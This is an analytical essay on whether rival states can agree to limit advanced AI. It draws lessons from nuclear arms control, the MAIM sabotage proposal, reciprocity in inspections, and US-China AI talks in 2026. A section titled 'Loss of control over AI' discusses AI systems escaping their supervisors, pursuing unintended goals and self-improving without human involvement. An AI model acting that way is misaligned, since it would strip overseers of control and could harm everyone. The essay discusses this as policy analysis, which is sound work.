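Mutual vulnerability does not require equal strength. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon writes that North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the weaker side can prevail by accepting more risk. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists write of "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on mutual vulnerability but not on equal forces.

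Economic interdependence also lets states hurt each other, but more slowly, and a state can reduce the harm by finding other suppliers and customers. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war.

A shared outside danger threatens both sides without giving either a weapon against the other. The alien invasion that Reagan imagined at Geneva in 1985 is a pure example. Two states facing such a danger have a reason to help each other, and neither has to threaten the other to keep the cooperation going.

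### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer drew on a report produced that spring by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes, so it proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Individual countries would do only safer work. If a government seized one of the plants, other governments would know at once and have time to respond. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, and it could not work without the Soviet Union.

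President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes two additions on matters the committee had deliberately left open. Baruch set penalties for violations such as owning an atomic bomb, and he wanted a simple majority to be able to impose them, so that no country could veto penalties against itself. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

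Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. At the end of December it abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's proposal, on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the plan was dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

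Each plan would have left one side exposed partway through. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its uranium deposits and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. If the deal had then collapsed, Washington would have kept both its monopoly and what it had learned about Soviet sites. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Even a completed deal would have favored the United States, because its scientists already knew how to make a bomb and Soviet scientists had not yet made one.

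The plan's failure therefore fits the idea that high stakes are not enough without mutual vulnerability. The Americans had a lead worth keeping, and the Soviet Union could escape its weakness by catching up. But there are several other explanations for the failure.

One rival explanation is that Stalin never wanted a deal. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces papers from Stalin's files, most of them from the last three months of 1946. They show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, but Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes that the two did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. This may not be a competing explanation, since their lack of interest in an agreement could have come from being behind in nuclear weapons.

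Baruch's changes are another possible explanation for the plan's failure. Without the clause on the veto, the plan would have been easier for Moscow to accept, but it would still have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet mines and plants while the country was hiding a crash programme to build a bomb. That exposure alone might have led Moscow to reject it.

The two sides could already hurt each other, even though the Soviet Union could not yet strike American cities. The United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had a large army in Europe. American leaders believed that Soviet troops threatened Western Europe, and the United States was rapidly bringing its own soldiers home. According to OSTI, this was why the United States would not surrender its bombs without adequate controls.

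In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied these years for lessons about new technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, but that the support may be shallow and cynical. A government can make a generous offer at little risk if it expects its rival to refuse.

Mutual vulnerability does not produce agreement on its own. The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, but they did not limit their missiles until 1972. A better test would compare similar proposals made before and after the vulnerability became mutual. The 1964 freeze proposal and the 1972 agreements are close to such a pair.

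### From the 1964 freeze to the 1972 agreements

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Moscow refused both the freeze and the extensive inspections that American negotiators asked for to verify it. Eight years later Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), neither of which included inspectors. One froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against such missiles to two sites in each country.

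One account attributes the 1972 US-Soviet arms control agreements to rough parity and accepted vulnerability. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have locked in the American lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers, and the Interim Agreement froze the totals at 1,618 Soviet and 1,054 American, although the United States still had more warheads and bombers. Neither government could now hope to win a nuclear war by building more missiles. In the ABM Treaty, each side also agreed to leave its own cities exposed by giving up nationwide missile defences.

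Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with removing the need for inspectors. In 1964, they argue, the United States could not check a freeze without inspectors, and neither side could safely admit them. American officials privately worried that Soviet inspectors would learn about warheads and the devices that help missiles get past defences. One senior official recalled that inspections were "no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". Later satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles.

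The dates weaken this account a little. Coe and Vaynman place SALT I in 1979, fifteen years after the freeze proposal, and attribute the different outcome to the launch of American spy satellites. But SALT I dates from 1972, and American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960. Their argument has to rest instead on how the cameras, coverage and confidence in the pictures improved during the 1960s.

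Parity and satellites arrived in the same few years, so the agreement alone cannot show which mattered more. Three other kinds of evidence could help separate their effects.

One test is a weapon that satellites could count but in which one side was far ahead. If monitoring was the only obstacle, the negotiators should have limited it. Heavy bombers nearly fit this description, since they stood on airfields in plain view and the United States had about three times as many as the Soviet Union. The 1964 proposal covered bombers but SALT I did not, which favours the parity account. However, the two sides also disagreed about which aircraft to count, so the imbalance may not be the only reason SALT I left bombers out.

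A second kind of evidence would be records of what each government would have accepted in 1964 on different terms. Some exist for the American side. A freeze would have preserved the American lead, yet officials concluded that they could not judge Soviet compliance without more access than they were willing to give in return. This supports Coe and Vaynman's argument. For the Soviet side, the most informative document would be a discussion of a freeze without inspectors. Inspections were evidently not Moscow's only objection. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that it also objected to being left behind in numbers, and they report that at one stage of the talks Moscow itself proposed inspections of declared missiles and missile factories.

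The third is the Soviet change of position on missile defences, which had been visible all along. The large radars that guide them are hard to hide, but in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told Johnson that defensive weapons were not a cause of the arms race. Within three years Moscow had accepted strict limits on them. A new view of vulnerability, or fear of American technology, can explain that reversal more easily than better satellites can.

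On this evidence, each account fits one of the two governments. Washington needed a way to verify compliance, and Moscow needed to catch up before a freeze was worth signing. If both obstacles had to be removed, mutual vulnerability was only one of the necessary conditions.

### The search for advantage

A third account, Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), questions whether Washington ever accepted its vulnerability. It shows that the Nixon administration was divided. Secretary of State William Rogers and the head of the arms control agency, Gerard Smith, wanted to stop missile defences because they thought these made war more likely. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce better missile defences than anything the Soviet Union could build.

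Laird wanted a system called Safeguard, with a dozen sites across the United States. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the whole system soon. They began to support strict limits on both sides, which would hold the Soviet Union to the few sites the United States could build anyway. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, they changed their position again, and the American delegation asked for four sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger eventually decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

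Some of this search for advantage survived in the treaty. Smith's camp had argued for a complete ban, which would have been easier to verify because any test would have been a violation. Laird's camp wanted to keep testing and would accept a higher risk of Soviet cheating in return. The final treaty allowed tests at agreed ranges and research on new technologies. It also let either side withdraw if its supreme interests were in danger, and the United States did so in 2002.

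Coe and Vaynman reply to this line of research that even a government bent on superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so wanting superiority cannot by itself prevent agreements. That is a fair point about why agreements fail, but Maurer's evidence is about why the 1972 treaty succeeded. It shows that a state can sign away its defences without accepting vulnerability for good. Congress did as much as the technical limits of missile defence to keep the United States vulnerable in 1972. For an agreement on AI, it may be enough that the leading state cannot pull away for the next few years, but its rival should expect it to reconsider if that changes.

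### Could AI remove nuclear vulnerability?

The United States and China are already mutually vulnerable because each can destroy the other's cities, so the more important question is whether AI could end that vulnerability. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, considers two ways this might happen and thinks both are unlikely.

AI might allow a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons, but the attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden store at the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would also have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could make this harder by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could calculate the odds of success well enough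 for a leader to trust them.

The other route is a near-perfect defence, but the attacker has the easier job. It can use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or small bombs smuggled in alongside drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Fearon links Poseidon partly to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

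Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are less confident. They worry less about any single weapon than about a state that could invent and field new weapons much faster than everyone else. Katzke and Futerman agree that AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrence to give its owner a decisive advantage, but do not argue that it could do so.

Fearon's argument is more convincing about what a defender could do than about how quickly it would act. Building new submarines takes years, and a state that thought its deterrent was weakening might turn to dangerous substitutes, such as hiding bombs in a rival's territory. Nuclear weapons also protect only what a country would risk nuclear war to keep. Fearon accepts that advanced AI could help a state win territory that matters less to its opponent, or disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

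If Fearon is right, a state would gain less by cheating on an AI agreement, because no secret model would let it conquer a nuclear-armed rival, but it would also have less reason to want an agreement. Fearon thinks the remaining military advantages of advanced AI do not justify all-out racing or attacks on rival projects, so a government that agreed could let a rival's project go ahead unchecked. But leaders may not share that view. In the same volume, Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it merely believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

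### Would a lead last?

Mutual vulnerability also requires that neither side can escape it by getting ahead, and the comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on this point. Daley argues that monitoring a rival's training runs appeals to both sides under three conditions. Both must expect AI development to continue. Neither can expect a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. And each must stand to lose more from an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise than it would gain by keeping its own work hidden.

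An invented example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose a lasting monopoly on advanced AI is worth 10 to a state, its rival's monopoly is worth 0, and staying roughly level is worth 5. An agreement keeps the two states level, while racing lowers each state's payoff by 1.

If the race is certain to end in a monopoly, a leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from racing, more than the 5 it would get from the agreement. Its rival expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so it would sign. Any state that puts its chance above 60 per cent will refuse. Two overconfident states can both refuse, for example if each believes its own chance is 65 per cent.

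If leads are short-lived, each state might have only a 10 per cent chance of a monopoly and an 80 per cent chance of ending up level with the other. Racing is then worth 1 + 4 − 1 = 4 to each, so both do better with the agreement.

Researchers disagree about which situation is closer to reality. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of months could grow quickly once AI systems do AI research without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

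Katzke and Futerman add that the leader has an opportunity only if AI improves military power suddenly. If the improvement is gradual, other states can keep up or interfere before the lead becomes decisive. A leader that refused to be monitored would therefore be betting on a sudden jump, and its refusal would reveal this to its rivals.

The answer can also change while an agreement is in force. Daley points out that as AI improves, governments may revise their view of how decisive the race will be, and disclosures that once reassured them may start to look dangerous. If both sides signed an agreement because leads were short, the leader would stop supporting it as soon as it thought it could pull far ahead.

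### Mutual assured AI malfunction

One proposal is to deter states from breaking away by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would do this to any state that made a bid to dominate the world with AI. If every major power knew this, none could expect such a bid to succeed. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

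The threatened responses would be increasingly severe. A state that saw a dangerous project under way could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The clearest red line would be a large group of AI systems designing their successors with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are realistic because frontier AI depends on data centres too large and hot to bury easily, laboratories with lax security, and a fragile chip supply.

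MAIM aims to stop an AI project before it is finished, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Nuclear deterrence instead relies on the victim's ability to punish an attacker afterwards. MAIM also depends on the vulnerability of AI projects rather than countries, and a state could make its project less vulnerable by moving its computers underground or guarding them better. Under the proposal, states would therefore avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. The ABM Treaty similarly kept each side from defending its cities.

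Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a natural path towards enforceable agreements.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this reasoning is circular. A state cannot threaten to punish something it cannot see, but under the proposal it could see it only after making the threat. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the related objection that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but this does not answer the objection, because a threat that depends on seeing the danger in time is less useful when visibility is poor.

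Critics also question the red line. MIRI notes that AI systems are taking over AI research step by step, so a state could keep edging forward without ever clearly crossing the line. Once fully automated research had begun, there might be little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid.

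The cyber example is encouraging but imperfect, since a blackout is an obvious event and a new research method inside a laboratory is not.

Another doubt is how much sabotage can achieve. MIRI points out that developers save their progress during training and can return to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two sets of strategy games about a race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other. This slowed both projects, but MIRI's analyst had not seen a game in which it halted development. Games cannot settle the matter, but a delay of a few months would hardly deter a state that expected to end up dominating the world.

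Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that even if sabotage works, a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could still help by making the most dangerous methods riskier than slower ones and by forcing a determined state to spend money on protection. The further steps on the ladder would add losses beyond the project itself. But as MIRI observes, threats against targets outside AI bring back the danger of a wider war, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

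Wildeford and Delaney conclude in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They cite unclear red lines, limited visibility, the difficulty of identifying an attacker, and uncertainty about whether the victim could retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme does not depend on identifying the attacker or on retaliation, because a state would expect to lose its project whether or not anyone learned who had destroyed it. This answers the last two objections, but the victim of an anonymous attack might blame the wrong country.

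MAIM also makes inspections harder to accept. An inspector who learns how a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it. The scheme's supporters could welcome this because it keeps projects vulnerable, but the inspected state would see it as a security risk. To accept inspections, that state would have to trust its rival to attack only a project that crossed the agreed line.

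### Loss of control over AI

AI could also harm the state that builds it. If a system became more capable than the people supervising it and pursued goals they had not intended, the damage might reach the builder, its rival and everyone else. This danger differs from mutual vulnerability because neither state can use it as a weapon, and the harm could occur without either one retaliating. The two states would be creating the danger themselves, so it is not quite a shared outside danger either.

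The difference matters most when one state is far ahead. A state with a decisive lead would no longer need to fear its rivals, but it could still lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which in theory is also when the risk of losing control is greatest. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten its owner. That risk could give the leading state a reason to accept limits when mutual vulnerability no longer does.

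But governments will hold back only if they believe in this kind of danger. Nuclear explosions convinced everyone that the bomb worked, but nobody has seen a superintelligent system escape control. In Gan's model, racing alone stops being worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe reaches 34 per cent. A government that put the risk at 40 per cent would therefore keep an agreement, while one that put it at 10 per cent would be tempted to break it. The more worried government might then refuse to sign. It would also have trouble convincing its rival of the danger, because the rival could suspect that the warnings were a trick to slow it down.

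A government may believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still pursue it because it thinks its own engineers are more careful than the other side's.

Both governments have acknowledged the risk in general terms. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which listed unintended problems of control among the dangers of the most capable AI and said the harm could be catastrophic. The declaration did not oblige anyone to stop or slow down. A year later an official American commission on relations with China recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

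By 2026 the warnings had become more specific, and some came from AI companies. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic said its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement and called for a pause in development. Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, considered such proposals unwise and unlikely to succeed. Ferguson thought neither Washington nor Beijing would accept limits on the race to human-level AI or superintelligence, particularly while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies had similar ambitions.

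Ferguson has a financial interest in continued development through investments in several AI companies and chip makers, but the point about other competitors does not depend on that. Two states that both feared losing control would gain less from restraining each other if a third could build the same system.

Ferguson did expect the United States and China to cooperate on narrower dangers, such as AI accidentally starting a war or helping terrorists. Fearon likewise thinks the two countries could share an interest in keeping AI-designed weapons away from terrorists, though the many peaceful uses of the same technology would make this extremely difficult. A government gives up much less by cooperating in this way than by limiting its most advanced work. It can agree that terrorists should not have a pathogen-designing model while continuing to build more powerful models for itself.

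Governments' statements are weak evidence of what they believe, since a warning is easy to issue and may slow a rival. Restricting their own most advanced projects before a rival had promised anything in return would be much stronger evidence.

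## Reciprocity and symmetry

A government is unlikely to hold back its own AI projects for long unless its rival does the same. Under reciprocity, each side grants access or shows restraint because the other does, and can stop if the other stops. This arrangement needs no court or police force, so it suits states that trust neither each other nor an outside authority. But each side must have something the other values, and the United States and China would have very different things to offer in an AI agreement.

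### How repeated dealings restrain enemies

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to enter computer programs in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game Lipson used to compare trade and arms. The simplest program, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move. Axelrod identified similar behaviour in the trench warfare of the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for weeks often held their fire, but retaliated promptly when the other side attacked. Friendship cannot explain this restraint, because their armies were trying to destroy each other.

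Axelrod and Robert Keohane (1985) argue in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* that reciprocity between governments requires both sides to expect to keep dealing with each other. Each must also be able to tell who has defected, aim its response at that party, and have enough reason to respond. Fast, reliable information makes all of this easier.

Axelrod's tournament payoffs show why it matters how quickly a player responds to cheating. Each player earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated, while a lone cheater earned 5 and its victim nothing. If a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, permanent cooperation is worth 30 points. A player that starts cheating gets only 14 if its partner responds after one round. Cheating is worth 28.7 if the partner takes six rounds to notice and 30.9 if it takes seven, so it becomes the better choice at seven rounds.

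The size of the response matters too. If one of two Tit for Tat players cheats by mistake, or seems to, they can go on punishing each other in turn indefinitely. Axelrod suggested making each retaliation slightly smaller than the offence, so that the quarrel dies down. But a state that can respond only by abandoning the whole treaty may let small violations pass. Gan's leading country was in this position, because it could punish cheating only by restarting a race it feared.

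In a 1986 review of Axelrod's work, Joanne Gowa objected that the theory pays too little attention to what happens inside each state. Perkovich describes a current version of this problem in *No Losers*. When leaders expect a compromise with a foreign adversary to hurt them more at home than it helps them, they will not negotiate limits, no matter how much both countries would benefit.

### Reciprocity without symmetry

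Two states are symmetric if they have similar things to inspect and similar things to lose, but reciprocity does not require symmetry. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. American inspectors were posted outside the factory at Votkinsk, and in return Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

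Keohane's *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986) defines "specific" reciprocity as an exchange of items of equal value between particular partners. In "diffuse" reciprocity, the partners may be a whole group, and they measure equal value less strictly and act more from a sense of obligation. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) criticises scholars for recognising only two patterns, in which states insist on both equal value and strict conditions or on neither. The INF Treaty suggests a third, since it was strict about conditions but not about equal numbers.

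Symmetry still makes a deal easier to negotiate and to keep. Applying the same terms to both sides is simple, and nobody has to justify it. Perkovich argues that if the military balance shifts after two states sign an agreement, the state that has lost out will become interested in cheating or leaving, and he thinks Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. A very strong state can also worry less about retaliation. Perkovich notes that the United States left both the ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal while the other side was complying, and that many foreign observers concluded it felt powerful enough to do so without severe consequences.

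### Inspections under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was reciprocal and nearly symmetric. Each country had thousands of warheads and a similar mix of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. According to NTI's *New START fact sheet* (2021), the treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both met the limits by the 5 February 2018 deadline.

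Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year in the other's territory. Up to ten were "Type One" visits, to bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight were "Type Two" visits, to sites with only non-deployed ones. START I had allowed 28, but Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia had far fewer sites by 2010 and that each visit could now cover more, in some cases as much as two of the old ones. The negotiators could therefore adjust for the number of sites and still give both countries the same quota.

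The United States and Russia used their inspection rights at a similar pace. Each carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 US government report. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* records 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones by October of the second treaty year. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when Russia declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one about a day later (*Air & Space Forces Magazine*, February 2012).

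Between visits, the two governments notified each other when they moved or changed their weapons. They had exchanged more than 2,300 of these notices by the 2012 report. Inspectors could then compare what they found at a base with what the other side had declared, so a false notice could be caught. The treaty was even stricter about telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describes an annual exchange of this data "on a parity basis" for up to five launches, which meant that neither side had to release more than it received. By early 2023 the State Department had counted 328 inspections and over 25,000 notifications.

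This direct form of checking accounts for 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms that Chennery and colleagues counted. But the 61 were not all chosen independently, since one treaty can contain many mechanisms and New START adapted most of its own from START I.

In the same data, treaty organisations and other institutions conduct only 21 per cent of all mechanisms, but they conduct nine of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms, in which one side demands access because it suspects a violation. The sample is small, but it suggests that rivals who inspect each other have mostly confirmed declarations. This weakness matters for AI because an agreement would also need a way to look for undeclared training runs.

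### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia complained that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the State Department replied that Russia had "everything it needs" to inspect American sites, including visas and approved aircraft. Each government could claim to be the injured party, so they disagreed even about who had defected, which any reciprocal arrangement has to settle first.

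On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Moscow said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but within weeks it stopped sending notifications. The Washington Times (2023) reported that on 1 June the United States stopped sending most of its own notifications but continued to announce missile test launches. The United States also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld telemetry. The State Department called these steps proportionate and reversible.

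The American response was close to Tit for Tat, but it did not bring Russia back to the treaty. Retaliation in kind works only if the other side still wants what it loses. Moscow had suspended the treaty over the war in Ukraine and Western support for Kyiv, and it had already decided it could do without the information that the United States then withheld.

The limits mostly survived. In January 2025 the State Department assessed with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above them during 2024, though it might at times have had slightly too many deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The doubt was about warheads because satellites can count missiles but cannot show how many warheads each one carries, which inspectors used to check. Even without inspectors, Russia had a reason to show restraint, since any large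 build-up would have freed the United States to do the same.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But by August they were not talking, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Washington had not taken up Putin's offer and said it wanted a better agreement that included China.

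Including China would remove the symmetry that made New START's equal numbers acceptable. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. If all three had the same ceiling of 1,550 warheads, China could more than double its arsenal. If each cut its arsenal by a tenth, the United States would give up about 500 warheads and China about 60, but the ratio between their arsenals would stay the same. If each gave up 500, China would have about 100 left.

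In November, President Donald Trump said China would agree to stop building weapons if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000, which he called "a hard thing to do for me". On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set out no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The article notes a possible opening in Xi's statement, which left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The three leaders' declaration gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

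### Ten visits each, or half the sites each?

An AI agreement would raise the same difficulty over inspections. Suppose state A has 100 large data centres and state B has 20. If each may inspect ten of the other's sites a year, inspectors will see 10 per cent of A's sites and 50 per cent of B's. Inspecting half of each state's sites would take 50 visits to A and ten to B.

A and B would prefer different rules, and each can honestly call its own equal treatment. B would object to equal visits because A's inspectors could see every site in B within two years, while B's would need ten years to see every site in A. B would therefore expose its programme faster and get less assurance in return. A would object to equal coverage because it would have to receive five times as many inspectors as it sent, and each visit would give B another chance to learn something useful.

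The rule's fairness also depends on the form cheating takes. The table gives the chance of finding at least one offending site in a year, assuming inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a violation.

| Rule | One bad site in A | One bad site in B | Five bad sites in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visits each | 10% | 50% | 42% |
| Half the sites each | 50% | 50% | 97% |

If a single data centre is enough to train a dangerous model, ten visits each leave B much less protected than A. But if a useful secret project would occupy one site in every 20, A would need five of its 100 sites and B one of its 20. Ten visits each would then catch A 42 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, which is nearly even, whereas inspecting the same share of each side's sites would make A much more likely to be caught than B. Negotiators would have to agree on how much computing a serious violation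 needs before they could agree on a fair quota, and that amount would change as algorithms improved.

They could instead aim to cover the same share of each country's chips. If A's ten largest sites held 60 per cent of its chips, visiting them would reveal far more than visiting ten random sites. But a country that wanted to cheat would then put its secret work in the smaller sites.

### Differences between the United States and China

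The invented ratio of five to one is close to the real one. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had identified, and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and both countries have built a great deal since, so the ratio is rough.

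The two countries are much closer on other measures. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one in a ranking based on users' preferences. With that lead, users would prefer the American model about 55 per cent of the time. The commentary also reports that by September, Chinese models were handling about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Usage on one platform is weak evidence of total use, but China could reasonably argue that having far fewer chips does not make it a junior partner.

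Another difference is that governments own missile bases, whereas private companies own most of the American data centres that Chinese inspectors would want to visit. The United States has dealt with private ownership before. Soviet inspectors monitored a Utah plant that belonged to a private company, Hercules, and the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets officials seek a warrant if a firm refuses entry. Many leading Chinese AI companies are private too, but they have much less power to resist their government. American firms may also fear that whatever a Chinese inspector learns will soon reach their Chinese competitors.

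The United States is also the more open society. Anyone can follow the construction of an American data centre through planning applications, company accounts, local newspapers and lawsuits. China therefore learns a good deal without inspectors, and Washington would gain more new information from an equal exchange of visits. Perkovich adds that cheating may be less risky for a state without competing parties, independent organisations or free media, because nobody inside is likely to expose it. American negotiators could use this to justify asking for more access than they gave, and Chinese negotiators would probably call that unequal treatment. They could also counter that several Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download and study, while the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed.

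A deal could balance these differences by having each side offer something different, as when the United States offered Russia a place in the space station in return for limits on missile exports. The obvious American offer would be access to advanced chips, which China wants and the United States restricts. But according to Huxiu, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer made clear in September that chip controls were not on the agenda for talks with China.

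### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The AI diplomacy of 2026 followed a reported near miss. Huxiu summarises a CNN report of 18 September that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has publicly connected the incident to the talks that followed.

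Two days after the CNN report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would tell each other about AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week ended with an agreement to hold an AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis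 communications.

The governments left most of the details open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. According to Huxiu, the two sides also disagreed about reciprocity. They had not settled who decides that an incident is a serious threat, or whether one country alone could set the threshold for reporting, and China insisted on equal terms. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also planned to share good practice in testing advanced models.

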